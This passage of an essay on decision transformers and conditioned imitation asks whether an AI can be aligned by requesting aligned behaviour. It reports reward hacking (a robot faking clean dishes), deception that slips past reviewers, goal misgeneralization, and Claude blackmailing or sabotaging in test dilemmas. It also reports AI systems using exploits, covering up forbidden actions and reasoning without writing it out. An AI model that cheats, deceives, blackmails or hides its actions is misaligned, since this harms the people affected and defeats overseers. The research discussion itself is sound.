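| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER matched or beat offline Q-learning on all three, and it still works by asking for a good result. Much of the problem came from labeling each attempt with its own outcome.

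### Missing and disconnected recordings

Even without luck, the recordings have to contain something close to the requested result. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the average return falls short of the request by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²,

where H is the number of steps, ε is the largest chance that a step turns out unexpectedly, and α is the share of recorded attempts that achieved the requested return. If nothing unexpected ever happens, ε is zero and the model delivers what its owner asked for, provided that some recordings achieved it. When the owner asks for ten plates and no recording shows more than eight, α is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

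With limited data, good attempts can be too rare to learn from. In one example, a task of H steps, the better option at the start is apparent only from returns that occur with probability below 10^(−H/2). If the task has 20 steps, seeing such a return would take about ten billion recorded attempts. Q-learning avoids this problem because the examples it needs of each useful step can come from different attempts.

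They found the same weakness in a simulation where an object had to reach a target inside a ring that carried a penalty. The recordings came from a random walk, so most attempts that reached the target had lost more in the ring than they gained. Models asked for a high return never learned to achieve a positive one. When the reward rose gradually towards the target, the models did well, but not as well as the best value-learning method. Value learning usually won on standard benchmarks, but a decision transformer did better on a dataset of only 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen.

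One enthusiast for decision transformers argued in 2022 that people underestimate imitation. Experts make random slips that an imitator need not copy. Different experts also have different strengths, so a network could combine one player's opening with another's endgame. Users could then ask for a high reward and expect a larger network to be better at inferring how to achieve it. Even ordinary behaviour cloning could plausibly avoid copying the slips. Combining different experts' strengths is much harder, because the network has to join parts of trajectories that never occurred together.

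Suppose some recordings show the robot moving plates from the dishwasher to the counter, and others show it moving plates from the counter to the cupboard. Its owner asks it to move plates from the dishwasher to the cupboard. Q-learning can assign a high value to having plates on the counter, because they can go from there to the cupboard, and then to moving plates from the dishwasher to the counter. A network trained by supervised learning has seen no example that starts at the dishwasher with the cupboard as the goal, and more recordings of the same two kinds wouldn't add one.

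In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) tested this in simulated mazes. They noticed that most of the test combinations in an older benchmark for joining trajectories were already in its training data, which may explain why supervised methods had done so well on it. They therefore collected new data in which each start and goal appeared separately but never in the same trajectory. Decision transformers and the simpler networks from *RvS* both struggled. Ten times as much data barely helped, and extra layers had no effect.

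These networks had learned only from mazes, so the experiment doesn't rule out Jang's hope that a model trained on language could recombine familiar parts. It does count against simply collecting more of the same data. Ghugare and colleagues got much better results by changing the labels. For a recorded action, they found another trajectory that passed close to the action's goal, then replaced that goal with a later point on the second trajectory. Moving a plate to the counter became an example of moving it towards the cupboard. This improved results on five of the six mazes and made success rates up to 2.5 times as high on some tasks. But the method requires a way to measure which states are close together, which can be hard to find when the states are images.

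### Where these methods stand now

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists coverage, joining trajectories and the choice of a target return among the limits of decision transformers. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, questioned whether asking for a good result is needed. They trained a small, simple network to imitate only the best recordings. On simulated walking and running tasks where the reward came only at the end, the simple network beat a decision transformer on seven of nine datasets, with an average score of 78 against 75, and took about a third of the training time.

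The difference in average score is well within the variation between runs, so the two methods probably performed about equally. That is still a poor result for the more elaborate method. The decision transformer did slightly worse when Omori and colleagues gave it only the good recordings, which suggests that it had learned something from the bad ones. In the Atari experiment, bad recordings gave it a clear advantage over filtered cloning. Jang's approach may need recordings as varied as the Atari ones to gain an advantage, though neither study tested this directly.

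Joining trajectories remains difficult, and value learning doesn't always do it well either. In *MSPR* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze after training on short fragments of routes. Goal-conditioned behaviour cloning scored 45, while two value-learning methods scored 44 and 34. The best method scored 93 by choosing intermediate goals. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that generates such goals on request. The model matched or nearly matched the best results on several similar tasks, but did not replace value learning everywhere.

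Larger networks may also help. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of a grid, then tested them on moves between diagonally opposite quarters. Agents that learned values by bootstrapping did slightly better than agents that learned them from complete attempts, but network size mattered much more. This fits Jang's preference for scale over special algorithms. However, all these agents learned values through live trial and error, so the result may not apply to networks that only imitate recordings.

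An impressive recent use of conditioning is in robotics. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that can fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. During each attempt, a separate network predicts how many steps remain until success. If it predicts 60 steps and, ten steps later, predicts 40 rather than the expected 50, the robot has saved ten steps, and the actions responsible have a positive "advantage". The team uses the advantage to mark each action as good or bad, then trains the robot's policy on all of them with the mark as an extra input. When the robot runs, the team sets that input to "good".

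This deals with several of the earlier problems. A sensible movement in a failed attempt can still count as good, the predictions average out much of the luck in what happens later, and no one has to choose a target score. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. It also clearly outperformed a more conventional RL method for training the policy. By October 2026, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) was using an adapted version as a baseline for a fleet of 96 robots.

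Amin and colleagues call their method RL, and it does rely on learned values, new attempts by the robot and human corrections. But the policy itself learns from good and bad examples by supervised learning and is then asked for good behaviour, much as Jang proposed. The biggest change is the label, which now reflects an estimate of how much each action helped.

Language models can use words as the label, as Jang preferred. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to produce each of its earlier answers given the written feedback on that answer. A user can then supply praise before the model answers, such as a statement that its code is correct, efficient and compact. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such methods preserve the whole critique, whereas ordinary preference training reduces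 it to a single number.

In the ideal case, the probability of an answer after such a request is proportional to how often the original model would give that answer, multiplied by how likely the answer is to receive that praise. If correct code and code that merely looks correct receive the same praise, the request doesn't make one more likely relative to the other.

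## Can an AI be aligned by asking it for aligned behaviour?

Some labels are the same for good work and work that merely looks good. This is a greater problem when engineers want alignment, meaning that an AI does what people intend. In Jang's paraphrase of his comments on *Just Ask for Generalization*, Igor Mordatch observed that predicting the next word had proved a good enough proxy for much of what people want from language models. But nobody had a good way to align large models, and many attempts had relied on RL.

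Jang wrote that alignment may lack a formula for scoring each example, and suggested making it another input to the model. Engineers would run a model and afterwards label each output with the alignment objective it met. They would then train a network on p(y | x, alignment objective) for many objectives and ask for the one they want. Jang admitted that "just asking the AI to be nice sounds flippant", but he thought such simple ideas deserved more attention because image models seemed to generalize better as they grew.

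Suppose two recordings show the household robot breaking a glass while clearing the table. In one it leaves the pieces in view, and in the other it pushes them under the fridge. Someone watching afterwards can label the first "left the damage where the owner would see it" and the second "hid the damage". This is hindsight relabelling, except that the labels describe how the robot behaved instead of which goal it reached.

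The method needs correct labels, and it needs the request to keep its meaning in situations that nobody has labelled. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are deceptive and reviewers catch 80% of those. The reviewers will label 92% of all answers honest, and about 2.2% of those will be deceptive. A network that learns the labels perfectly will therefore deceive its users about 2.2% of the time when they ask for honesty. That is much better than 10%, but the remaining deception is all of the kind that reviewers miss, which has risen slightly from 2% of answers to 2.2%. More data from the same reviewers won't reduce it.

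### The case for a conditioned imitator

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a fuller case for the approach without mentioning Jang. It starts by comparing two ways to make a picture of a cat. Adjusting an image until a classifier is as confident as possible that it shows a cat produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur, while asking an image generator for a cat produces an ordinary one, because the generator imitates real pictures. The post expresses hope for a similar difference between an agent that maximises a score and one that imitates people who scored well.

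An agent trained on recordings of human behaviour can learn not to break vases without breaking any. The recordings also reflect values that the designers forgot to put in the reward. If people never knock over vases, an agent that imitates them is unlikely to do so, even when the reward ignores vases. For the same reason, it should be less likely to discover new ways of cheating, deceiving people or resisting being switched off.

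The post's appendix relates this kind of asking to RL. Let p₀(τ) be the probability that a plain imitator produces trajectory τ, and R(τ) the reward for it. An agent can favour high rewards by choosing trajectories with probability

π*(τ) = p₀(τ) × exp(β × R(τ)) / Z,

where β sets how strongly it favours reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The Atari decision transformer chose its target returns with the same kind of weighting. The policy π* is also the one that maximises

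E[R(τ)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ p₀).

The last term contains the KL divergence, the average of log(π(τ)/p₀(τ)) over the trajectories that the policy π produces. It is zero if π matches the imitator and grows as π favours things the imitator rarely does. Engineers often use this penalty when they fine-tune language models with RL. To see why the two policies are the same, substitute the definition of π* into the expression, which becomes

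(1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first part doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second part is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*.

Suppose the robot can wash the dishes for a reward of 5 or hold a photograph of clean dishes in front of its camera for a reward of 10. The imitator washes the dishes 99% of the time and cheats 1% of the time. With β = 1, the weights are 0.99 × e⁵ ≈ 147 and 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220, so the robot cheats about 60% of the time. This mixture maximises the penalised reward at 5.9, compared with 5.4 for always cheating and 5.05 for the original imitator. With β = 0.5, the robot cheats 11% of the time, and with β = 2, more than 99%.

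For this form of request, asking and optimising have the same ideal result, and the safety comes from staying close to human behaviour rather than from avoiding RL. The equivalence also assumes that the agent controls the whole trajectory. One commenter pointed out that a step-by-step version would be too optimistic in an unpredictable environment because it would treat lucky events as the agent's choices, which is the mistake behind the gamble example.

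Jang is nervous about exponential weighting and prefers to ask for a result in, say, the top 5% so far. If cheating made up 1% of past attempts, it can then make up at most 20% of new ones. But an agent that only imitates people can't do much better than the best of them. To surpass them, Jang proposes letting the agent act and adding its own attempts to the training data, which could gradually make cheating common in that data.

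A commenter argued that this might not be gradual, because a capable model could learn from one successful cheat that far higher rewards were available and switch to cheating at once. The author replied that if one of 10,000 attempts is a cheat, it is still only one of the 500 best, so training a model to reproduce those 500 would do little to make it cheat every time.

Even on Jang's assumptions, the delay could be short. Suppose a dataset of 20,000 attempts contains one cheat, every cheat ranks in the top 5%, the model copies that group exactly, and its new attempts replace the whole dataset each round. One cheat becomes 20, then 400, then 8,000. Jang suggests reserving half the dataset for human recordings, but this only slows the growth to 10, 100 and then 1,000, when cheats fill the top 5%. People would have a few rounds to notice the cheating and give it a low score.

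The proposal also requires people to demonstrate safe behaviour, which they can do in a kitchen but perhaps not when managing a complex electricity grid. The author acknowledges that unfamiliar inputs could still produce unfamiliar behaviour, and that imitation doesn't rule out a model that behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal.

### Experiments with labelled text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a simple version of asking for good behaviour. They trained small language models (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic classifier scored each sentence for offensiveness, and the team put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of the sentence based on its score. After training, they started each new text with the "good" marker. They compared their method to decision transformers and did not cite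 Jang's essay.

The average offensiveness score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011, and the marked model did about as well as the ordinary one on tests of language understanding. The team ran similar experiments on personal information and on the formatting of Python code. Discarding the worst documents worked well too, but on these two tasks it reduced the models' general ability more than any other method. These results support Jang's view that a network can learn from bad examples without imitating them.

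Introducing the markers earlier in training reduced leaks of personal information. The leakage score was 0.0013 when the markers were present throughout training, 0.0018 when the team introduced them halfway through, and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. The team also tried fine-tuning with RL but left out the results because they weren't competitive, so we can't tell from this experiment whether asking works better than RL.

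It is also weak evidence about the harder kinds of alignment. The same classifier supplied the labels and scored the results, so the score measures agreement with the classifier, including its mistakes. A classifier can often detect an insult from a single sentence, but detecting a lie usually requires knowing the facts. The markers also gave limited protection against hostile users. When another language model searched for prompts that would produce bad output, the scores for bad output kept rising through all ten rounds.

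Later work used larger models and different labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used each document's web address as the condition. Asking for text from English Wikipedia made the output less toxic, especially in a model trained with addresses, although nobody had labelled anything as harmful. This resembles adding "Unreal Engine" to an image prompt to get better pictures.

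In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on data in which they had scattered a warning tag through harmful passages. At each step of generation, a search procedure considered several continuations and discarded the half most likely to lead to the tag. The researchers were therefore asking the model to avoid bad text rather than to produce good text.

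The team measured how often harmful requests succeeded after further training on harmless mathematics problems, which can wear away a model's safety training. The rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on ordinary data. Keeping only the safest documents raised it to 43.8%, perhaps because the model never learned to recognise harmful material. The team then tried other changes to the data:

- Adding rewritten versions of harmful documents that explained the dangers lowered the rate to 33.6%.
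- Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%.
- Adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%.

The complete system, with tags and search, reached about 8%. More than half of the improvement came from better training text alone, without the tags. The tags also helped, but they had to be there from the start. When the team added them only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) extends this work by varying when the tags and the other safety data enter training.

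### Requests in unfamiliar situations

In all these experiments, researchers asked for qualities that a classifier could recognise in text. A more serious failure would be a model that learned the wrong meaning of "aligned" because it fitted the training data as well as the right one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated something similar in CoinRun, a video game where an agent passes obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skills in the new situation but did not pursue the intended goal.

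The CoinRun agent learned by RL, but labels can be just as ambiguous as rewards. If every recording labelled "honest" also happens to please the owner, a network can learn that honest behaviour is whatever pleases the owner. The CoinRun levels had randomly generated layouts, but the coin was always at the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. So variety helps, as Jang expected, but only if it includes cases where the intended rule and the alternatives would lead to different behaviour, and for alignment somebody has to think of those cases.

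Jang's proposal assumes that a model trained on cases people can check will also behave well in cases they can't, a leap that alignment researchers sometimes criticize proposals for leaving unexplained. His evidence that image models generalize better as they grow doesn't make this assumption much safer. Mistakes of ability tend to get corrected because they have visible consequences, such as a stack of plates falling when a robot misjudges it. But if the robot has learned to flatter its owner instead of helping, the flattery may keep working indefinitely. A model could therefore become better at almost everything without becoming more honest.

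One response is to study how goals generalize until engineers can predict it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects they hadn't faced together. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a score for each object could predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of new pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after a second stage with a different goal, which fits the finding that safety labels work best when they are present from the start. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicted an agent's preferences from its training history, but only in these small mazes.

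Another difficulty is that a language model asked to behave like an aligned AI may produce whatever its training text associates with AIs, including the scheming found in science fiction. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues found signs of this in Claude, Anthropic's language model (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). They placed it in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers think that where safety training left gaps, the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about fictional AIs.

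This suggests changing what the model associates with AIs. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

The team also compared ways of teaching good behaviour. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the test dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced this only to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples using extra instructions that led the model to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. This reduced the rate to about 3%. Asking for good behaviour had produced useful training data, and training on it made the model behave well without being asked.

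The most encouraging result came from training on a different kind of example, where a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas that closely resembled the test, which had reduced it to about 1%. The advice training also generalised better to a broader set of automated audits. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

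These results support broader alignment training if the examples are good. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the team skipped the final step of rewriting the advice to fit the constitution. The results support Jang's recipe less strongly, because the model learned from carefully written good examples rather than from a labelled mixture of good and bad ones.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) does not cite Jang's essay, but it is the closest recent match to such a mixture and shows how it can go wrong. The researchers taught a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions marked A correctly and refuses questions marked B, while Bob does the reverse. The questions are otherwise identical. After supervised training, the model introduced itself as each character about half the time. If the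 researchers began its answer to a B question with "I am Bob", it could answer correctly, so asking for the right character worked.

They then used RL to reward correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The drop occurred because the model had taken on the persona of Alice, who refuses B questions, not because it had lost the ability to answer them.

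The mathematics is simple. Treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight wᵢ and earns an average reward rᵢ on the training tasks. If r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture, RL pushes policy i up or down in proportion to

wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄).

This expression includes only rewards on the training tasks. A policy that behaves well in training and terribly elsewhere will grow just as fast as one that behaves well everywhere, if they start with equal weights. Reviewers who see only training tasks will also give both policies the same label.

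In another version, the model learned policies that answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. RL on questions marked 2025 and then 2026 taught it to answer those, but it still refused every question marked 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues built these failures deliberately and call the setup artificial, so the experiments show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

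Failures also occur in models that nobody designed to fail. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anyone who labels its behaviour afterwards by reading only what it wrote may therefore have less evidence of whether it was honest.
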